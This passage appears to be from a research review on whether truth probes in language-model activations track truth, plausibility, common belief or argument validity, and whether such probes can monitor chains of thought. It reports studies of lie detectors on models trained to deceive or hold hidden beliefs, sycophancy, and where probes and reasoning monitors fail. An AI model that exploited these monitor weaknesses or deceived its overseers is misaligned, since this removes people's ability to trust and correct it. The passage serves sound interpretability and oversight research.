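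Probes may also rely on a statement's wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on the words of the same statements instead of on model activations. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the word-based classifier scored 50 per cent on negated vocabulary statements, while the published probes for the two larger LLaMA-2 models scored 96 and 99 per cent. But after training on "x is larger than y", the word-based classifier got every statement of the form "x is smaller than y" wrong. The probe for LLaMA-2-13B got 93 per cent of them wrong, and the probe for LLaMA-2-70B got 45 per cent wrong.

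Negation caused similar failures in Levinstein and Herrmann's supervised probes. They scored between 37 and 56 per cent on negated statements when trained only on statements without "not", and five of the six did worse than chance. Adding negated statements about another topic to the training data raised accuracy to only 53–63 per cent.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, in *Truth is Universal*, explained this by showing that true and false statements separate along two directions. One, here called g, separates true from false whether or not the statement contains a negation. The other, h, reverses when the statement contains one. In a simplified version, measured from the center of each group, the activations are:

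- true affirmative: g + h
- false affirmative: −g − h
- true negated: g − h
- false negated: −g + h.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the direction g + h. If g and h are at right angles, its score for a true negated statement is (g + h) · (g − h) = |g|² − |h|². If h is longer than g, this score is negative and the probe tends to label true negated statements false. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements removes the problem, because h cancels out of the class averages and leaves only g.

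The direction h is positive for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so it could represent the association between Paris and France, a possibility that Marks and Tegmark had raised. In that case, h would have more to do with text probability than with truth.

*Truth is Universal* reports that a probe using both directions was 94 per cent accurate on simple statements and 95 per cent accurate on lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether g was a basic feature of the model or a combination of several other features. One of the researchers replied that they could not rule out a combination, because nobody can test every kind of statement.

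Plausibility is probably part of such a combination, because balancing affirmative and negated statements doesn't separate it from truth. Adding "not" to "Paris is in France" makes the statement false, implausible and no longer commonly believed, so all three properties change together. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from being "commonly believed".

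### What the context says and what a character believes

Truth probes are usually trained on isolated statements, but models usually process statements in context. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma compared the vector between true and false statements with and without added context in four models. The two vectors were roughly orthogonal in early layers and closer together in the middle ones. Context also tended to push true and false statements further apart. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) likewise describes truth directions as context-sensitive. This sensitivity matters most when the context is a set of premises.

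A probe can also track what someone has told the model. *Believe It or Not* (2025) gave models false facts, either in the prompt or through further training, and used truth probes to compare the false version with the real one. On multiple-choice questions, the probes mostly favored the false version in both cases. Encouraging a model to question its beliefs lowered the scores of false facts from the prompt more than those from training.

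Role-play has a weaker effect. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, such as Charles Darwin. To vary belief while keeping truth the same, the main comparison used two sets of statements that are false today, one that the character would have believed and one on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

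Sturgeon and colleagues had a model play 15 characters, either by prompting it or by fine-tuning it on answers in character. For every character and with both methods, the probe's score fell less or rose more for falsehoods the character would have believed than for other falsehoods. But the absolute changes were small. On a scale where typical false statements score 0 and typical true ones score 1, fine-tuning raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The model's behavior changed far more, since it adopted the character's identity in 98 per cent of its answers.

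These false beliefs scored 0.43 after fine-tuning. If the two figures are on the same scale, the beliefs must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, when the model was not playing a role. True statements from the same periods scored 0.86. The probe may have given intermediate scores to falsehoods that many people once believed, or that still sound reasonable. But the statements were more complex than the training data, which could have moved their scores towards the middle. Comparing the original model's scores for the two sets of falsehoods would help decide between these explanations.

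Probe scores also did not match how firmly models defended false claims. A more thorough form of character training raised the scores of false beliefs by 0.12, and the model defended them 62 per cent of the time when challenged. Training on harmful examples, which led to broader misbehaviour, raised the scores of some falsehoods, such as denials of historical atrocities, by 0.28, but that model defended its false claims slightly less often, 56 per cent of the time.

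### The correct answer and the expected answer

When a model answers truthfully, the correct answer is also the answer it is about to give. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tests a probe trained only on such cases. It uses a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

With allies, the secret value and the answer that the game prescribes are always the same. A probe trained on these conversations to detect the secret value is therefore identical to one trained to detect the prescribed answer. With rivals, the two are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for one is determined by its AUROC for the other:

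AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it deceived the rival every time. In the last layer, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth, which means an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer. A new probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals detected the truth perfectly from the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth.

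The new probe had about twice as many training examples, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra data. Because the prompt contained the secret value, the probe may have found only a copy of it instead of a judgment about truth. Probes trained on conversations with allies don't always follow the prescribed answer. Two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret value was, and in those models the AUROC for the truth was 0.815 and 0.969.

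Two probes that work perfectly on truthful conversations can disagree on other conversations. For one version of the instructions to Llama-3.1-8B, a newly trained probe and a probe trained under different instructions both classified every conversation with an ally correctly. In conversations with rivals, the newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 for the truth, while the other had an AUROC of 0.986.

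In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) found a related problem in ordinary question answering. Tran trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged when the model answered again. On questions the model got wrong both times, the probe's score rose in 79 of 80 cases. The probe seemed to track whether the model would keep its answer rather than whether the answer was true. Results from Llama-3-8B gave some support to this finding, but the finding did not hold up on new questions in four other models.

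### A stress test of lie detectors

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight existing methods on 15 characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. In the easier version, true answers came from an ordinary assistant and false ones from the character, so the instructions alone revealed which answers were true. In the harder version, both answers followed the character's instructions.

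Three further tests made truth conflict with another property:

- For text probability, the prompt contained wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made another wrong answer more likely.
- For a character's belief, the instructions described someone with a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13.
- For compliance, the wrong answer followed an instruction and the right one didn't. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the model gave either "(13)" or "[11]".

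The table gives the AUROC of five probes for Llama 3.3 70B. A value near 0 means the probe ranked true answers below false ones.

| Training data | Character, easier | Character, harder | Text probability | Character's belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Simple statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
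| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on simple statements, like those used by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues, passed the text-probability test. But it usually ranked "[11]", which followed the instruction but gave the wrong sum, above "(13)", which gave the right sum but didn't follow the instruction. Models learn during training both to be truthful and to follow instructions, so the two may have become linked in their activations.

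To break this link, von Klinski and colleagues added questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly. A probe trained on these questions and on simple statements passed all three tests, as expected, since the added questions were designed to separate truth from compliance and text probability. The probe's success with the 15 characters is better evidence, although those tests also contrast truth with compliance and probability.

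Other hidden influences probably remain. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on the three special tests but had an AUROC of only 0.171 on the harder test with characters. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026), which introduced the probe, also found that all its detectors based on activations or output probabilities became much less accurate on models trained to hold hidden beliefs.

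The new probe has not been tested on cases where truth and common belief conflict. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the ordinary assistant answered correctly, so truth and the assistant's usual answer always agreed. They call the target the model's "default belief", which describes what these tests measure more accurately than "truth" does.

### When a probe might be reading a belief

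The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four stricter conditions for saying that a model represents something as true, which Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. The representation must usually match the facts (accuracy), influence what the model does (use), treat logically related statements consistently (coherence), and work the same way across topics (uniformity).

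Large models scored well on accuracy, and steering them along the probes' directions reliably changed their behavior, but coherence was only moderate. Training on varied data produced directions that were consistent across topics. Individual attention heads gave the most encouraging results.

Other work finds that probes can fail on examples unlike those they were trained on. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on factual truth fail to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, and probes trained on sycophancy fail on factual truth. Training on every kind of example together still produced a direction that worked for all of them. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) limited the number of dimensions a probe could use to predict whether answers were correct. With two dimensions, the probe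 still beat chance on the kind of questions used in training. On questions about more obscure facts, its performance dropped sharply below 256 dimensions and reached chance at 16. A probe can therefore do well on familiar kinds of questions by using a simple signal that helps little on other kinds.

Meeting all four conditions would make it more reasonable to say that a model has beliefs, but would not show that a probe tracks truth instead of common belief. Common beliefs are mostly accurate, they could influence a model's answers, and they cover every topic. They are also fairly coherent, since people who believe a statement usually reject its negation.

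### Surprising truths and popular falsehoods

The clearest way to separate truth from plausibility is to test a probe on surprising truths and popular falsehoods, with obvious truths and falsehoods for comparison. No published study appears to do this. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) comes close, but it examines models' answers instead of their activations. It showed models obviously true or false examples, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", then tested the models on surprising truths and common misconceptions. During training, the models' answers switched back and forth between what was true and what merely sounded true, so they did not steadily improve.

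Researchers have trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that pairs truthful answers with common misconceptions. The dataset has no separate group of surprising truths, and its truthful and false answers differ in style. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a logistic regression classifier scored 0.731 on these pairs because the truthful answers are longer and more cautious. A classifier trained to judge whether one text supports another scored 0.311, below chance, because it gave higher ratings to the confident wording of the misconceptions.

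Negation can also be a clue to whether a statement is true. The simplest way to correct the myth that ostriches bury their heads in the sand is to say that they don't, so true statements about myths often contain a "not". *Judging by the Cover* (2026), which tries to remove such clues from truthfulness tests, warns that attempts to write a false answer with a negation often produce a true one.

A good test would therefore use people's ratings of plausibility and include affirmative and negated statements of similar length in all four groups. The most informative result would be the AUROC for surprising truths against popular falsehoods, which would be close to 1 for a probe that tracks truth and close to 0 for one that tracks plausibility. The model must also have learned the facts, because a probe cannot recover information the model lacks. Researchers could check this by asking the model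 about each statement in several ways, but they should report the statements it gets wrong separately instead of discarding them, because those are the cases where the truth and the model's usual answer differ.

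## Whether truth probes respond to what follows from the premises

Most of the truth probes described so far scored statements in isolation. When a statement is the conclusion of an argument, a probe might respond to how believable it is regardless of the premises, to whether it follows from them, or to how likely it would be if they were true. These possibilities would produce different scores in the four cells.

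### Predictions for the four cells

| What the probe tracks | Valid, plausible (robins have feathers) | Valid, implausible (whales walk) | Invalid, plausible (roses are flowers) | Invalid, implausible (mice are insects) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | High | Low | High | Low |
| Validity | High | High | Low | Low |
| Truth given the premises | High | High | High | Low |

If all mammals walk and whales are mammals, then whales must walk, so a probe that tracks truth given the premises should give "whales walk" a high score. The premises about roses leave open whether roses are flowers, so the score should depend on prior knowledge, which also makes it high. Prior knowledge makes the score for "mice are insects" low.

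This fallback applies only when the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out. In some invalid arguments, the premises rule the conclusion out, which should lower the probe's score for it however plausible it is. The syllogisms of Bertolazzi and colleagues don't include such cases, because all their invalid arguments use premise pairs from which nothing follows.

A probe that perfectly tracked truth given the premises would still be a biased measure of validity. It would accept every argument except those like the one about mice, which gives a belief bias score (CE) of 0.5. The students in the 1983 study had a CE of 0.47, but they also rejected 44 per cent of the valid arguments with implausible conclusions, which this probe would accept.

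### Scores with and without premises

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues tested how premises change the scores of truth probes. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and two versions of OLMo-7B, one of them trained to follow instructions. They took premises and conclusions, which they call "hypotheses", from two datasets.

SNLI pairs a description of a picture with a second statement about it, called the hypothesis. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" counts as entailing "The children are wet". This standard is looser than validity, since the children could be wearing waterproof suits. The model never sees the picture, so it has little reason to believe or doubt the hypothesis before reading the description.

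EntailmentBank contains school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there support the answer "December". The researchers created contradictions by combining the same premises with the wrong answer, "June".

Each prompt calls the premises "correct" or "incorrect" and ends by doing the same for the hypothesis. The probe reads the activation at the final word. If x⁺ is the activation when that word is "correct" and x⁻ the activation when it is "incorrect", the score is

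score = ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)].

The researchers trained probes with logistic regression, difference-in-means, the label-free method CCS, and a new variant of CCS that looks for a boundary across which x⁺ and x⁻ are mirror images. They trained each kind of probe once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses preceded by premises called correct. The table shows average scores for the logistic regression probes at their most accurate layer in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Without premises, the average score was about 0.50.

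| Dataset and training | Entailed, premises "correct" | Entailed, premises "incorrect" | Contradicted, premises "correct" | Contradicted, premises "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank, hypotheses alone | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| EntailmentBank, with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| SNLI, hypotheses alone | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| SNLI, with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

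When the prompt presents the premises as correct, probes score entailed hypotheses well above 0.5 and contradicted ones well below it, even if the probes were trained on hypotheses alone. But the EntailmentBank averages exaggerate the influence of the premises, because every entailed answer in that dataset is also the right answer to the question and every contradicted answer is wrong. A probe unaffected by the premises could therefore produce some of the gap between the averages of 0.78 and 0.24.

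Comparing each hypothesis with itself avoids this problem, because its plausibility stays the same. Schouten and colleagues define the premise effect as

PE = score after a premise called correct − score of the hypothesis alone.

On EntailmentBank, the average size of this effect was above zero for every kind of probe, and larger for probes trained with premises. There was also no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premises. So these probes do not track plausibility alone.

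### Irrelevant and denied premises

A probe that tracks truth given the premises should respond only to premises that bear on the hypothesis. To test this, Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with scrambled letters or with unrelated sentences and measured how far the score moved, as a multiple of the premise effect:

E1 = |score after scrambled premise − score alone| / |PE|

E2 = |score after unrelated premise − score alone| / |PE|.

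E1 and E2 should both be 0. For the logistic regression probe trained on EntailmentBank hypotheses alone, E1 was 1.04 and E2 was 0.90, so a string of random letters moved the score about as much as the real premises did. On SNLI, the figures were 0.99 and 1.11. Training with premises lowered all four figures to between 0.52 and 0.72. The larger Llama 2 was not consistently better, and its E1 on EntailmentBank was 1.80 for the probe trained on hypotheses alone. The problem also appeared without probes. The probabilities that the smaller model itself gave to "correct" and "incorrect" produced an E1 of 0.96 and an E2 of 0.90 on EntailmentBank.

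These errors measure the size of a change, not its direction. If scrambled text raised every score by the same amount, E1 would be high, but the probe would still rank the hypotheses in the same order. Dividing by the premise effect also gives large errors for hypotheses whose scores barely changed with the real premises, although the researchers trimmed extreme values. A high E1 therefore makes a single score, or a change in it, hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the probe treats real premises and random letters alike.

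The other two errors concern premises that the prompt calls incorrect. Let r be the effect of a denied premise divided by the effect of the same premise when affirmed:

r = (score after denied premise − score alone) / PE

E3 = r if r is positive, and 0 otherwise

E4 = |1 − r|.

E3 is the error under the assumption that the model accepts what the prompt says about the premise, so a denied premise should no longer support the hypothesis. E4 is the error under the assumption that the model relies on its own judgment of the premise, so it should make no difference whether the prompt affirms or denies it. Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.50 alone, 0.80 after the affirmed premise and 0.59 after the denied one. Then r is 0.3, E3 is 0.3 and E4 is 0.7. The two errors always add up to at least 1, because no model can fit both assumptions at once.

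Denying the premises lowered the score of entailed hypotheses from 0.92 to 0.60 on EntailmentBank but only from 0.90 to 0.81 on SNLI. If the model relied on its own view of the premises, denial should have had a smaller effect on EntailmentBank, because the model has its own knowledge of the science facts in that dataset but not of the pictures described in SNLI. For the probe trained on SNLI hypotheses alone, entailed hypotheses scored slightly higher after a denied description (0.71) than after an affirmed one (0.67).

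The probe may be responding to shared subject matter. A mention of children and water makes "the children are wet" fit the text better, whether or not the prompt presents the description as true. Sturgeon and colleagues likewise acknowledge that truth probes may track coherence. Another possible explanation is that the prompt is ambiguous. Someone who rejects the description "four children are playing in some water" may only mean that there are three children, who would probably still be wet.

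In its later layers, the instruction-trained version of OLMo-7B distinguished affirmed from denied premises more sharply than the base version did. Instruction training may therefore make models more likely to accept what a prompt asserts, as a test of validity requires.

### Changing the premises inside the model

Schouten and colleagues also shifted the larger Llama 2's activations for EntailmentBank premises that the prompt called correct. In layers 8 to 14, they moved these activations towards the "false" end of the truth direction, then scored the hypothesis along the same direction. Scores fell for entailed hypotheses and rose for contradicted ones, as expected if the model uses this direction when it draws inferences. The text stayed the same, so the plausibility of the hypothesis cannot explain the change.

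The largest change was about 10 percentage points. By comparison, a prompt that called the premises incorrect lowered the average score of entailed hypotheses in this model by 9 to 28 points, depending on the probe. The truth direction therefore seems to carry some of the premises' influence.

### Newer models

All four models in that study date from 2023 or 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the four consistency tests on newer ones. In the closest follow-up, Adarsh and colleagues measured how far added text rotates the vector between true and false statements. They compared relevant passages with five kinds of irrelevant text, from random characters to passages about other statements.

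In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, relevant passages rotated the vector for political claims by 12 to 14 degrees more than irrelevant text did. For claims about geography, the difference was 1 to 7 degrees. In Qwen3-4B, irrelevant text often rotated the vector more than relevant text. So a passage's relevance can change how much it affects newer models' representation of truth, but irrelevant text still has an effect. These measurements are of the vector's direction, not probe scores, so they can't show whether E1 and E2 have fallen.

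Context can even reverse how a probe ranks true and false answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to recognise factual answers in Gemma 3 27B, then gave the model a scripted conversation in which an AI system makes claims about chakras and finally describes itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about these topics above true ones, while its scores for general science questions barely changed.

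Plausibility alone can't explain this reversal either, because the questions didn't change. But the conversation repeatedly states its claims without giving premises that imply them, so the probe may track what a speaker has said or the role the model is playing. The effect was also much weaker when the text was clearly a science-fiction story. Premises introduced with "suppose that" might likewise move a probe less than premises stated as facts.

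### "Not", "and" and "or"

Some researchers have tested truth probes on simpler logical relations, such as negation. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B. The researchers conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe barely better than guessing could pass.

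Bao and colleagues also trained probes on single statements and tested them on pairs joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, every probe beat chance on both, and results for "and" were better on three topics. But a probe could do this without representing either word. Suppose it just counts the true statements in each pair:

| Pair | Probe's count | Correct label with "and" | Correct label with "or" |
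|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 2 | True | True |
| One true, one false | 1 | False | True |
| Both false | 0 | False | False |

With "and", every true pair scores 2 and every false pair scores 0 or 1. With "or", every true pair scores 1 or 2 and every false pair scores 0. The AUROC is therefore 1 in each test, even though the probe gives "true and false" the same score as "true or false". Comparing those two directly would show whether the probe responds to the logical word.

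In another test, the probes again did better than chance at judging answers to questions about a passage. A model could answer many of these questions without the passage, such as what to call compounds that accept electrons. A test of whether probes use the passage would need passages that contradict common knowledge. Another test used summaries of news articles, which depend more on the text, but the accurate and inaccurate summaries came from different datasets, so they may have differed in style.

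Bao and colleagues found that wrong examples earlier in the prompt hardly affected how well probes judged later answers, as measured by AUROC. This is compatible with the finding that irrelevant premises strongly affect scores, because an earlier sentence can shift all the scores without changing their order, and AUROC depends only on the order.

According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary facts also transfer well to "logical truths" such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". But these statements are familiar and themselves true, so a high score doesn't show that the probe can recognise a valid argument for a false conclusion.

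Judging validity usually takes several steps, so a truth probe from an early layer might also miss validity because the model has not yet worked it out. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared simple facts with statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes could classify simple facts as true or false almost perfectly from layer 4, but could do so for counting and arithmetic statements only in much later layers. Probes also transferred less well as the number of steps increased.

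### How plausibility can look like validity

A probe can have a high AUROC for validity without responding to the premises. Suppose a test has 100 valid arguments, 80 of them with plausible conclusions, and 100 invalid arguments, 80 of them with implausible conclusions. A probe that tracks only plausibility scores every plausible conclusion 1 and every implausible one 0.

There are 10,000 ways to pair a valid argument with an invalid one. The probe ranks the valid argument higher in 80 × 80 = 6,400 pairs and lower in 20 × 20 = 400. The other 3,200 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore

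(6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000 = 0.80.

But among the plausible conclusions, every argument scores 1, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.50. The AUROC is also 0.50 among the implausible conclusions. Calculating it separately within each class shows that the probe cannot detect validity.

For a probe that gives only these two scores, the overall figure is

AUROC = ½(1 + share of valid arguments with plausible conclusions − share of invalid arguments with plausible conclusions).

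Plausibility alone gives a score of 1.00 on EntailmentBank when entailed hypotheses are the valid cases and contradicted ones are the invalid cases, so a probe can score perfectly there without detecting validity. It gives 0.50 on the syllogisms of Poddar and colleagues and 0.46 on the test set of Bertolazzi and colleagues, so a probe that tracks only plausibility would not score well on either.

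Separate classes do not fully solve the problem, because some plausible conclusions are more plausible than others. If the valid arguments happen to have more believable conclusions, a plausibility probe can still score above 0.50 within the class. The safest approach is to use each conclusion in both a valid and an invalid argument. For example, "some dogs are canines" follows from "all labradors are canines" and "all labradors are dogs", but not from "no dogs are cats" and "no canines are cats".

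### An experiment that would settle the matter

A decisive experiment could have five steps:

1. Train a truth probe on simple statements, both affirmative and negated, and then freeze it, so that nothing about it changes when it meets an argument.
2. Run arguments from all four cells through the model, using each conclusion with premises that entail it and with premises that don't.
3. Record the probe's score at the end of the conclusion, in every layer.
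4. Repeat the test with made-up words, with unrelated premises and with no premises.
5. Ask the model whether the conclusion follows, vary the words it must answer with, and record the scores again just before it answers.

Researchers would then calculate AUROC for validity within each class of plausibility, and AUROC for plausibility within each class of validity.

| What the probe tracks | Validity, among plausible conclusions | Validity, among implausible conclusions | Plausibility, among valid arguments | Plausibility, among invalid arguments |
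|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Validity | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Truth given the premises | 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The bottom row gives a range because a guaranteed conclusion should score slightly higher than a likely one. Even a tiny difference can produce a high AUROC if it is consistent, so the result depends on how noisy the scores are. The last column separates the two hypotheses more reliably, because plausibility should not affect a validity probe's scores when all the arguments are invalid.

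Freezing the probe is essential because a probe trained on arguments could learn to detect validity directly. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, trained probes on short arguments, some valid and some not. One invalid argument starts from the premises that a desk is pink if it is cool and that it is pink, and concludes that it is cool. The probes detected validity almost perfectly by layer 21 of 36 in Qwen3-8B and layer 24 of 48 in Gemma-4-12B. So information about validity is available in recent models, at least for short arguments with neutral content. It is still unknown whether a truth probe detects it.

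Using made-up words in an argument removes most prior belief about its conclusion. A probe that tracks truth given the premises should give all valid conclusions high scores, whatever words they use. Among invalid arguments, its scores should be high for plausible conclusions, intermediate for conclusions with made-up words and low for implausible conclusions. A probe that tracks validity should give all invalid arguments low scores. Made-up words also differ from the probe's training data, which could shift every score, so researchers should also compare valid and invalid arguments that both use made-up words.

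Varying the answer words separates validity from the answer the model is about to give. The model could be told to answer "yes" if the conclusion follows on half the trials, and "yes" if it doesn't on the other half. If the probe's scores reverse when the instruction does, the probe is tracking the answer. Scores recorded before the question appears provide a second check.

Putting a nonsense word in both premises, as Stephens and colleagues did with people, would keep the probe from reacting to an obviously false premise. Researchers should also run the test on a classifier that sees only the wording. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that such a classifier, trained on comparisons of numbers, scored 0.49 on Spanish vocabulary, where the published truth probes scored 0.97. A similar gap on syllogisms would rule out simple wording cues as the explanation for the probe's score.

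The experiment could also apply the probe to a sentence such as "It follows from these premises that whales walk". This sentence is true exactly when the argument is valid, so a probe that tracks truth should give it a high score for a valid argument, even though "whales walk" is false. If the probe's scores separated valid from invalid arguments only in this form, the model would be representing validity as a fact about the argument rather than a property of its conclusion.

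The 1,280 syllogisms from Bertolazzi and colleagues would be enough for a first attempt. Each plausibility class contains 270 valid and 370 invalid arguments, which gives a standard error of about 0.02 for an AUROC near 0.5. The real uncertainty would be larger, because the syllogisms are built from the same ten sets of terms.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes criteria for validating truth probes but leaves a test involving logical reasoning to future work. Bertolazzi and colleagues came closest. They derived a plausibility vector from single statements, much as one would derive a truth probe, and used it to change the model's judgments of validity. They did not report how arguments in the four cells score along that vector without intervention. Measuring this would take little more than running their existing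 syllogisms through the model again.

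## What plausibility-driven checks miss in reasoning

Even a truth probe that can't detect validity might help check reasoning. A chain of thought contains many statements, and a probe can score each of them with very little compute. If the reasoning goes wrong, a false statement along the way might reveal the mistake.

### The argument for monitoring reasoning with a truth signal

The full argument for this kind of monitoring runs as follows:

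1. A model's activations contain a signal of whether a statement is true.
2. Each step in a chain of thought asserts a statement, so a probe can score it.
3. A valid step from true statements always leads to another true statement.
4. If the statements so far are true and the next one scores as false, the step that led to it is therefore invalid.
5. If every statement scores as true, every step is valid.

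Valid steps preserve truth by definition, so the warning about false statements holds as long as the signal is accurate. The reassurance at the end does not follow, because it assumes that true statements must come from valid steps, when invalid steps can also produce them.

A student might simplify 16/64 by crossing out the 6s, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid, since crossing out the 3s in 13/36 would give 1/6, which is wrong. A perfect truth detector would miss the error because 16/64 does equal 1/4. It would miss any invalid step that ends in a true statement, and a plausibility detector would also miss invalid steps that end in believable falsehoods.

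People and models also often reason from suppositions, so a step doesn't always assert the statement it contains. The standard proof that √2 is irrational starts from the supposition that √2 = a/b for two positive whole numbers with no common factor. Squaring both sides gives a² = 2b², so a is even. Writing a as 2c gives b² = 2c², so b is even too. But then a and b have a common factor, which contradicts the supposition, so √2 is irrational. Every step is valid, but a truth signal that ignored the supposition would flag a² = 2b² as an error, because no positive whole numbers satisfy it.

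A signal that tracked truth given the context would handle the early steps better, because a² = 2b² follows from the supposition. Once the proof reaches the contradiction, the signal could no longer separate one statement from another, because every statement follows validly from contradictory premises. The signal would also have to drop the supposition exactly when the proof concludes that √2 is irrational.

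Probes trained on single statements may respond to plausibility or common belief instead of truth. If so, they will reject valid steps towards surprising truths.

### A surprising truth from computer science

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely held conjecture about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every setting can take 2ⁿ attempts. Better algorithms replace the 2 with a smaller number, but under the hypothesis the time must still grow exponentially with *n*.

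On October 26, 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation, which The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that it came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, where 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*.

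A check based on plausibility or common belief would have rejected this conclusion, and probably some of the statements leading up to it. Nobody appears to have run a truth probe on the proof, so this is a prediction. But a probe can only use what the model has learned, and a model trained before October 2026 would have learned from many papers that treat the hypothesis as probably true.

Many of those papers proved that some other problem is hard if the hypothesis holds. Their proofs are still valid, but now that the hypothesis has been refuted, they no longer give any reason to think the other problem is hard. In a model that had learned of the refutation, a truth signal might be lower for their conclusions, even though the proofs haven't changed.

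### How many errors a plausibility check would catch

An example with invented numbers shows how these failures add up. Suppose a model writes 2,000 reasoning steps, and 10 per cent are invalid. Sixty per cent of the invalid steps end in a plausible statement, and 10 per cent of the valid steps end in an implausible one. A check flags 90 per cent of implausible statements and 5 per cent of plausible ones.

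| | Number of steps | Number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid, implausible conclusion | 80 | 72 |
| Invalid, plausible conclusion | 120 | 6 |
| Valid, implausible conclusion | 180 | 162 |
| Valid, plausible conclusion | 1,620 | 81 |
| Total | 2,000 | 321 |

The check catches 78 of the 200 invalid steps, or 39 per cent. It flags 321 steps in total, so about 24 per cent of its flags are correct, compared with 10 per cent if it flagged steps at random. But a step that passes the check still has a 7 per cent chance of being invalid, down from 10 per cent before the check.

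A better detector of plausibility would hardly help. A check that flagged every implausible statement and no plausible ones would catch 40 per cent of invalid steps, because the other 60 per cent have plausible conclusions. Only 31 per cent of the steps it flagged would be invalid. It would also fail the within-class test, because it would flag valid and invalid steps at the same rate when they are equally plausible.

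False alarms also accumulate over a long argument. The check flags 13.5 per cent of valid steps. If its mistakes are independent, it will flag at least one step in 94.5 per cent of arguments with 20 valid steps.

The results depend on the kind of reasoning. In proofs by contradiction, far more of the valid steps end in implausible statements. If half of the valid steps do and the other numbers stay the same, the check flags 933 steps, of which 78 are invalid. That is 8 per cent, so a flagged step would be slightly less likely to be invalid than a step chosen at random.

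Verifiers are models that check reasoning step by step. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) argue that accepting an incorrect step usually does more harm than rejecting a correct one (a false alarm), because later steps build on the mistake, whereas the model can retry after a rejection. They prove that a good enough verifier can turn a model with a small chance of getting each step right into a much more reliable one.

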